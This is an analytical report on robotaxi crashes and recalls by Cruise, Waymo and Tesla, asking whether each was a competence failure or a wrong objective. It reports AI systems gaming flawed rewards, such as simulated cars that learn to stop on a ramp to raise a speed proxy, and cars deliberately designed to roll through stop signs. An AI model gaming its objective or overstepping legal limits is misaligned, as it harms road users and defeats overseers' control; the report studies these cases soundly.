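At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

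The main technical evidence is an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released it with some passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the analysis's timelines and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its forecasts of her movement and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision between the two. The software took no action because it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. The robotaxi sent a braking command half a second after she landed and hit her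 at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking the moment she landed, and thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had reason to be cautious earlier, since it had tracked her as she was stranded in traffic and then hit by another vehicle a few feet away. Yet the car behaved as though it was no longer tracking her, and when it finally braked, it was responding to an obstruction it had not identified.

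Koopman also points out that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car detected her correctly and its prediction was right, so if it broke the law, the fault probably lies in the priorities or rules that Cruise gave the planner. Still, speeding up did not cause the collision.

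The dragging followed from a chain of errors that Exponent reconstructed in detail:

1. The car registered a collision. To work out which part of the car had hit something, the software consulted its record of where nearby objects had been just before impact.
2. The woman was lying so close to the car that the lidar units used for this purpose could see only her raised leg. The record wrongly placed her beside the car.
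3. The software concluded that this was a side collision. Cruise had programmed a less severe response for side collisions, which was to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software therefore decided that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

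The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One wheel spun against her body, the software registered that the wheel speeds did not match, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

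Cruise's software would have kept the car still under its existing rules if it had located the pedestrian in front of the car. Labelling her correctly would not have changed its response, because after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. This strongly supports the competence reading, because correcting that one location error would have corrected the behaviour without changing what the car was designed to do.

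Cruise's own description of the defect supports the same conclusion. In its November 2023 recall notice, quoted by NHTSA and covering software on 950 vehicles, the company said that the cars might try to pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response".

The design nevertheless made the error much more dangerous. Pulling over is meant to bring a car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. Waiting in a traffic lane for a minute does little harm, whereas driving off with someone under the car can kill them. Cruise let the software move the car based on one uncertain inference about where the impact had been. Koopman argues that the software should have needed a human operator's permission, since it had just lost track of a person who had been hit. Exponent agreed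 that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

When Cruise briefed regulators the next day, its staff did not mention the dragging. They relied on a video, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate found no proof of intent to mislead, however.

Two earlier Cruise crashes also involved software that relied on a wrong prediction. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a robotaxi that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022. Its software had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, even though the Prius was going too fast to do so, and it hit the robotaxi. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear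 from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. The adviser concludes that such systems lack judgement under uncertainty.

### Waymo's towed truck, gates and chains

On December 11, 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it straddled a traffic lane and a turning lane. Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup was not facing the way it was travelling. Nobody was hurt. Waymo finished updating its cars in January 2024 and filed a recall covering 444 of them in February.

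Waymo's explanation makes this a clear prediction failure. As in Uber's error, the software relied on how that kind of object usually moves when the object's actual movement was better evidence. With a correct forecast, the planner would presumably have kept clear of the pickup, because nothing suggests that its objectives favored hitting it.

In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, concerned that its cars were hitting clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid. About a week later, a Waymo hit a utility pole in Phoenix. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, having already updated the software by the end of 2024. Its cars had 16 of these collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries.

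The public accounts of this recall do not establish which part of the software failed. It may have been perception, since a chain across a driveway is thin and may return too few lidar points to be detected. It might also have been prediction, if a car detected a gate but wrongly predicted that it would open, or planning, if a car detected a chain but treated it as too slight to matter. A failure of competence is the most likely explanation, since there is nothing to gain by driving into a gate, but no published log confirms it.

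### The child in Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into a side street. A line of five vehicles was waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her with the front right of the car. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

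The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings, based partly on video from the school and the car. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) says the car was moving at less than 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo said its system had detected the child and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026).

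If these accounts are right, the car detected the girl and responded quickly. The harder question is whether it should have been going more slowly beforehand. With steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds:

- from 17 mph to 6 mph: 17² − 6² = 253
- from 15 mph to a stop: 15² − 0² = 225.

A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the place where the Waymo hit her. This rough estimate suggests that driving slightly slower, at the limit that applied 40 feet back, could have prevented the collision, though the published findings do not give the car's actual braking.

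The choice of speed depends on both forecasting and priorities. A planner might choose 17 mph because it underestimates the chance that a child will run out from between parked or waiting cars, or because it estimates that chance correctly but gives too much weight to progress along the route. Better forecasting would fix only the first fault. It is also possible that the car drove exactly as Waymo wanted and that Waymo's standard of caution was too low. Any fault would then lie with the company's intentions rather than with the car's competence or alignment.

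NHTSA has been investigating this choice since January 28, when it estimated that 3,067 cars used the same generation of software. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. The agency said it would also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and how they actually behave. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by early September. In November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

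### Where the errors lay

The evidence for a competence problem is strongest in Cruise's dragging incident and Waymo's collision with a towed truck. In each case, investigators or the company identified a specific factual error by the software, and the same software would probably have acted safely without it. Better tracking would also have prevented the Uber crash, but it would have left in place braking rules that could still have endangered the next person who stepped out too late for a gentle stop. The Santa Monica crash isn't yet evidence for either explanation, because nobody outside Waymo has published what the software predicted or how it weighed caution against progress.

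| Case | What the software represented wrongly | What the car did | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | What Herzberg was and where she was going | Continued towards her, then held off braking for a second | Errors of perception and prediction, made worse by human design: discarded positions, delayed braking and a disabled backup |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Where the woman was at impact, and where the lane ended | Pulled over with her underneath | Errors of perception and mapping, made worse by a human design that let the car move off without a check |
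| Waymo, towed truck, 2023 | How the pickup would move | Two cars drove into it | Error of prediction, by Waymo's account |
| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–24 | Not established | Drove into barriers at low speed | Probably a competence failure, but the stage is unknown |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | No error established | Braked from 17 mph and hit a child | Still open: the main question is whether the planner, or Waymo's standard for it, allowed too high a speed |

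## Have automated cars failed because they were given the wrong objective?

Most of the crashes in the previous section began with a factual error, such as a wrong label, position or forecast. Some other incidents are harder to explain as failures of competence, because the cars seem to have had correct information and followed the priorities their designers gave them.

### Tesla's rolling stops

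In October 2020 Tesla sent some of its customers a software update that let their cars roll through certain stop signs. The cars were running Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance feature that needs a human driver's supervision, so they were not robotaxis. Tesla described the function in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car would make a "rolling stop" only if all of these conditions held:

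- The driver had enabled the function in the car's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had a good enough view on the approach.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

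Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on Twitter that there had been "no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The recall notice says only that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

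Better cameras and forecasts would not have removed this fault, so the case is an exception to the claim that automated cars break the law because they perceive or plan badly.

The rolling stop is not a clear alignment failure either, at least if alignment means trying to do what the developer or operator wants. Tesla wanted the cars to roll through stop signs, and so, presumably, did the drivers who had enabled the function. Tesla's decision conflicted with the law, but the software carried it out as intended, just as Uber's software did with the one-second braking delay.

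### Waymo and the utility pole

Waymo's 2024 collision with a utility pole is a better candidate, because Waymo didn't want its cars to hit poles. On May 21, an empty Waymo on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix drove into a pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Nobody was hurt. The poles in the alley stood at street level inside yellow lines, according to The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024).

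Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless-capable cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says that a car could hit a pole when all four of these conditions held. The pole stood within the road, and the car's map marked no hard edge around it. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around.

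Waymo has not explained publicly how it calculates damage scores. A planner does need some way to distinguish things it can safely hit from things it can't, or it would brake for every drifting plastic bag. The score could do this job in two ways, and they lead to different verdicts:

- **An estimate of physical damage.** The software wrongly believed that hitting the pole would do little harm. This is a factual error and so a competence failure.
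- **A weight in the cost function.** The software knew what the object was, but its formula put too low a price on hitting it. This is a misspecified objective.

To tell whether the car underestimated the damage from a collision or gave it too little weight, an engineer would have to find out where its score for that damage came from. A planner that multiplies the chance of a collision by this score gets the same total and picks the same path in either case, so the car's behaviour cannot settle the question. If Waymo had trained the score to match the damage seen in real or simulated impacts, it was an estimate, whereas a score somebody had typed into a table of object types was closer to a weight.

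In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, argues that the car correctly classified the object as a utility pole, but that a setting somewhere in the software marked utility poles as acceptable to hit. He thinks this setting applied to every utility pole, though he admits he is speculating about the mechanism. The recall notice fits at least as well with a score that varied from one pole to the next, since it lists the low score as a condition that might or might not hold. Its reference to the perception system also favours a factual error. Waymo's earlier recall over the towed pickup is much less ambiguous, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) names "incorrect prediction of the future motion of another vehicle" as the source of the risk.

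According to The Robot Report, Waymo said a software update corrected the error behind the low damage score. Waymo also updated the map to add hard road edges around poles. Koopman calls the map change a workaround. That seems right, because a car that avoids a pole because of a line on its map may still have the wrong score for the pole. He also asks how the score got through review, simulation and road tests. He guesses that the cars had no trouble driving down the middle of an alley, so the fault appeared only when one pulled over.

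### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has also deliberately changed what its cars are designed to favour. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that Waymos had begun to creep forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian had completely cleared the road. Many human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing such behaviour to get passengers to their destinations sooner. He argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect. Waymo said its own data showed that the change had made the cars safer.

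By the end of the year, people in San Francisco had clearly noticed the change. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) describes a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, told her the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

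Ludwick's example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. A human would usually cross the line to get past the truck, and Waymos now do the same. In the general cost function described earlier, giving more weight to delay and less to a technical breach of the law would produce this change, although Waymo has not said how it made it.

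Some of the other incidents probably weren't intended. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. The car may have missed the sign. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without stopping, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. If the story is true, the car behaved as Tesla's did, but only Tesla had chosen that behaviour.

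An earlier test shows how hard it can be to tell whether a car fails to stop because of a bad prediction or because of a preference. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, repeatedly stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco to see whether approaching Waymos would stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, they stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts. Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion. A car that misread Fowler's intentions would have made a prediction error. But Waymo also said that a car might decide not to stop if vehicles in the next lane don't yield. That is a policy about when to yield, and predicting Fowler's movements perfectly would not change it.

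### The dead-end street

In the autumn of 2021, Waymo test cars with safety drivers aboard kept driving into a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, turning round and leaving. A resident, Jennifer King, told CBS News that there could be 50 a day (*Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*). Bloomberg later reported that the cars had used her driveway for three-point turns, sometimes after waiting in line, and that the noise had woken her at two in the morning.

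Educated Guesswork's blog post about the episode, *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You*, says that there was "some kind of alignment problem". Waymo may have trained its cars to save time or wear, and given no weight to the neighbours' sleep. The post argues that this explanation is incomplete, because the trouble came from dozens of cars all making the same choice, and one car turning in a driveway would hardly bother anyone. The queue also suggests that the manoeuvre may not have been the quickest option.

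The post compares this to a busy server restarting. If every computer tries to reconnect at once, the server may fail again, so engineers make each computer wait for a random time, and for longer after each failed attempt. This is slightly worse for any one computer but much better for all of them together. Waymo could have limited the number of cars using the street in a similar way, and the post describes it as puzzling that the company apparently hadn't.

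Waymo's explanation undermines both the time-saving theory and the idea of a locally sensible shortcut. A spokesperson told Vice (*Waymo Self-Driving Vehicles Keep Going Down the Same Dead-End San Francisco Block*) that the company had picked the street because it wanted to drive there and learn from it. The cars had to turn round because the city had closed Lake Street to through traffic, so they could not leave that way. If this is true, the cars were there to practise rather than to get anywhere quickly, they obeyed the traffic rules, and the nuisance came from how often Waymo sent them.

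The blog's point about the number of cars still matters. A cost function that scores one car's path has no term for what the rest of the fleet is doing, so a choice with a negligible penalty can become a serious nuisance when thousands of identical cars make it.

### Reward functions that would accept a crash

Companies don't publish the formulas in their cars, but academic researchers publish theirs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications on driving with reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. It covers research prototypes from 2020 and earlier, most of which drove only in simulation, but it is still useful because it gives tests that anyone can apply to a reward or cost function before a car uses it.

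| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of for good outcomes | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Mismatched preferences | The function ranks two trips differently from nearly everyone | It scores a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | It accepts more danger than people would | It approves of driving that crashes every few kilometres |
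| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns points | Driving in circles to collect the reward for progress again and again |
| Missing attributes | Something important has no effect on the score | Harsh acceleration costs nothing, so the ride is unpleasant |
| Redundant attributes | The same harm counts twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the formula until the driving looks right | The adjusted formula has unknown effects in untested conditions |
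| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem | Nobody else can check the formula for the other faults |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the function is faulty. Failing one of the others is a warning.

In 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, designers clearly rewarded a style of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or overtaking. Designers do this because the main result of a trip comes only at the end, and software learns faster with feedback along the way. But the software may then maximise these extra rewards at the expense of the result. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

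One test for mismatched preferences compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the trip with the crash higher.

The test of risk tolerance adds a completed trip. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the chance of completing it. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

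G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crashed).

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points if it crashes. Staying parked earns 0, a completed trip earns 10, and a crash halfway earns 5 − C.

With C = 3, the crash earns 2 points. This beats staying parked, so the function fails the simpler test. With C = 50, the crash earns −45, and the point of indifference is

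0 = 10p − 45(1 − p), so p = 45/55 ≈ 0.82.

That is 4.5 completed trips for every crash. Those trips cover 45 km, and the trip that ends in a crash adds 5 km, for a total of 50 km per crash. Under the function, any car that crashes less than once every 50 km would be worth sending out. The function therefore permits appalling driving, even though a penalty of 50 sounds severe beside a reward of 1.

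For this simple reward, the acceptable distance per crash in kilometres equals the crash penalty, C, as long as C is above 5. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres has to set the penalty at a million points. None of the published functions had a penalty close to the equivalent of that. Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would crash, and found that a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable under even the most cautious function. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

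Small penalties are practical early in training, when the software crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value. Waymo's 2022 study took something like the first approach by combining reinforcement learning with imitation. Its reward gave no points for progress, so crashing could never have scored better than staying parked, and the car learned to move by copying human drivers.

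If a car trained with a bad reward function drives badly, the function isn't necessarily the cause. A car that crashes often in simulation may also have learned poorly from a good function. Most of the publications reported success by a measure other than the training reward, which made it hard to tell whether the function or the learning was at fault.

### When a more capable system does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when a system gets better at pursuing a flawed reward. This study is also dated, and its models were much smaller than today's, but it tests the question directly. The researchers wrote a "true" reward for each of four simulated tasks, and nine "proxy" rewards in total that differed from the true ones. They trained software on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward.

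In one task, the software controlled cars trying to merge onto a busy highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward was for short average commutes, while the proxy reward was for high average speed, which sounds similar. Smaller models merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raised the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 2,200 metres to go. If the last car merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 88 seconds. The average speed rises from 22 to 23.8 metres per second, even counting the stationary car as zero. But if that car waits ten minutes before it can drive on, the average commute rises from 100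 seconds to about 117.

Three of the four traffic proxies led to worse results on the true reward. Across all four tasks, five of the nine proxies did, and four of those declines were sudden. As the models grew, their behaviour changed in kind at some threshold, as when the cars stopped merging. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that extrapolating from weaker models would miss it. In the traffic simulation, giving the software more precise control of acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

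The other four proxies didn't cause this kind of damage. In a version of the Atari game *River Raid*, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and scored more. A flawed objective becomes dangerous only if the software can find a way to score well on it while doing badly at the real task, and in some tasks there are few ways to do that.

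These results support the argument that a wrong objective and a lack of ability need different remedies. A more capable planner would have avoided Waymo's collision with the towed pickup, but a more capable merging model caused the jam on the ramp. The researchers built in the wrong objectives on purpose, so the experiments don't show that any robotaxi has one.

Since then, the field has moved from writing rewards by hand towards learning them from data, as *DriveReward* and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (both 2026) describe. Learning could avoid some of the crude errors that Knox and colleagues found, but they saw no way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right answer. They recommended applying at least the same eight tests to it.

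### Are these just human design errors?

Someone who holds the competence view can accept all this and reply that people made these mistakes. Tesla's engineers wrote the rule for rolling stops and, if Koopman is right, somebody at Waymo gave utility poles the wrong setting. The cars had no aims of their own that competed with their makers', and a software update fixed each fault. Knox and colleagues lend this reply some support when they object that terms such as "reward hacking" unfairly blame the software for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

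However, blaming the engineers for the wrong objective doesn't show that these were competence failures, because the car still had that objective. A misspecified objective is by definition a human design error, and researchers count it as one of the two main routes to misalignment.

The claim that such errors are visible is only partly true. Tesla's rule was easy to read once somebody asked, but it was in customers' cars for about 15 months before Tesla withdrew it. Waymo found the low damage score because a car hit a pole. A learned reward is harder to inspect, since there may be no line of code that sets how much a pole matters.

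The claim that they are correctable is much stronger. Waymo began updating its software eight days after the pole crash and finished updating both the software and the map eight days later. A planner that recomputes its costs many times a second uses the new formula as soon as engineers install it. It cannot keep the old formula and would gain nothing by hiding it. The more serious worry about misalignment is about systems that might keep their old objective and hide it.

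Correcting one formula does not guarantee that a car will behave as intended, though. In February 2023, a year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving (Beta). Fortune (2023) reports that the examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included failing to stop completely. The cause may have been different, since several faults can make a car roll through a stop sign.

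### Whose wishes count?

The standard for judging a car so far has been what its designers wanted. But a car on a public road affects many people who had no part in designing it. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, local residents and society at large. These groups often want different things.

| Behaviour | Company | People in the car | Other people | Traffic law |
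|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stop | Wanted it | Drivers had enabled it | Nobody asked them | Requires a full stop |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck | Wants it | Save time | Traffic behind benefits, oncoming drivers bear some risk | Rules conflict |
| Creeping forward at a crosswalk | Wants it | Save time | Can alarm pedestrians | Technically forbids it |
| Turning in the dead end | Wanted practice for its cars | Safety drivers, few passengers | Disturbed the residents | Permits it, according to Waymo |

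Bindley's interviews show the division between passengers and pedestrians. One regular passenger used to find Waymos too timid to take downtown. She now takes them there, although they sometimes startle her by passing very close to other cars. A pedestrian was taken aback when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it, and he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found similar problems for people outside the cars, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

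If Margines is right that assertive cars are more predictable and therefore safer, some of this conflict disappears, because pedestrians benefit too. The evidence for this comes from Waymo, which has a commercial reason to want faster trips. Koopman draws the opposite lesson from Fowler's test. He thinks Waymos should stop conspicuously for anyone standing in a crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he accuses the company of caring more about expansion than about children's safety. Waymo says its performance has improved.

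Knox and colleagues propose measuring everyone's gains and losses in money and adding them up. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued each death avoided at $11.6 million. If a rolling stop saves a passenger three seconds and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the saving is worth about 1.7 cents, and an extra risk of death of one in 700 million would cancel it out. This turns part of the dispute between Tesla and NHTSA into a factual question about how dangerous rolling stops are. It doesn't settle whether a company may impose even a tiny risk on people who never agreed to it, or who should decide.

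Christiano defines alignment by what the operator wants. Waymo operates its own cars, so by his definition a car that serves the company at other people's expense isn't misaligned. A chauffeur who double-parks on an employer's orders is likewise doing what the employer wants. Defining alignment by the interests of everyone affected would make the word cover every conflict between a business and the public, including many that involve no AI.

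The two problems need different remedies. Waymo has every reason to fix a car that fails to do what the company wants. But if Waymo wants something that pedestrians object to, better training will only make the car do it more reliably, and somebody outside the company has to intervene. NHTSA intervened with Tesla, and rolling stops ended within weeks. The police in San Bruno could do much less about the illegal U-turn, because California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver.

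## Why did Waymo cars keep passing school buses and entering closed lanes after fixes?

Waymo needed a little over two weeks to correct the software and maps that let a car hit a utility pole. Two other problems continued after Waymo tried to fix them. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update that the company called complete on November 17, 2025. They also entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, after a June update meant to keep them out.

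### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo that approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, and stopped. The car then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove along the bus's entire left side. The agency opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

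Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to Claims Journal. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The sequence was as follows:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
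2. Its software judged that the car might be blocking that bus or another "priority vehicle".
3. A feature designed to keep the car out of such vehicles' way took precedence over waiting, and the car drove on.

The feature already existed, but the trouble began with a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed an update so that the cars no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying still for a bus.

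Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo believed the update had meaningfully improved performance. Waymo also turned down a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

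On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the fix, another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the other side of the road. Three human drivers went past the bus. The Waymo then sent a prompt to remote assistance, staff elsewhere who give cars information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The school district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

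On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but the total is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

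The fix may have worked better than "a majority" suggests, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet was growing. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at two million a week. Perhaps 38 school weeks passed between the fix and the query, or about 150 million miles if the fleet averaged four million a week. If NHTSA had identified 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, to use invented counts, a majority would have come after the fix even though the rate per mile had fallen by about 80%.

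The incident rate after the fix also depends on when the incidents happened. If all 30 had happened by the end of March, over perhaps 40 million miles, the rate in those months would have been only about a third lower than before the fix. NHTSA's statement therefore shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not how much it helped.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving three times in 2026. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

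| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
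| October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed lanes eight times | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Stopped freeway rides nationally the following week |

The eight autumn entries presumably include three cars that drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. The next day on Interstate 280, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass a police traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

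On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the order became public on November 17. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, where the DMV has no authority. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists in the cars.

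Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One is for the closed lanes, and the other is for how the cars respond to police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that fault on November 6.

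At the start of December 2026, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and it has given no timetable.

### What regulators have found

Most of the technical explanations come from Waymo. A recall report is the manufacturer's account, and NHTSA's publication of it does not mean the agency has confirmed the cause. In its reply to the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency acknowledges Waymo's notice and asks the company to check the details.

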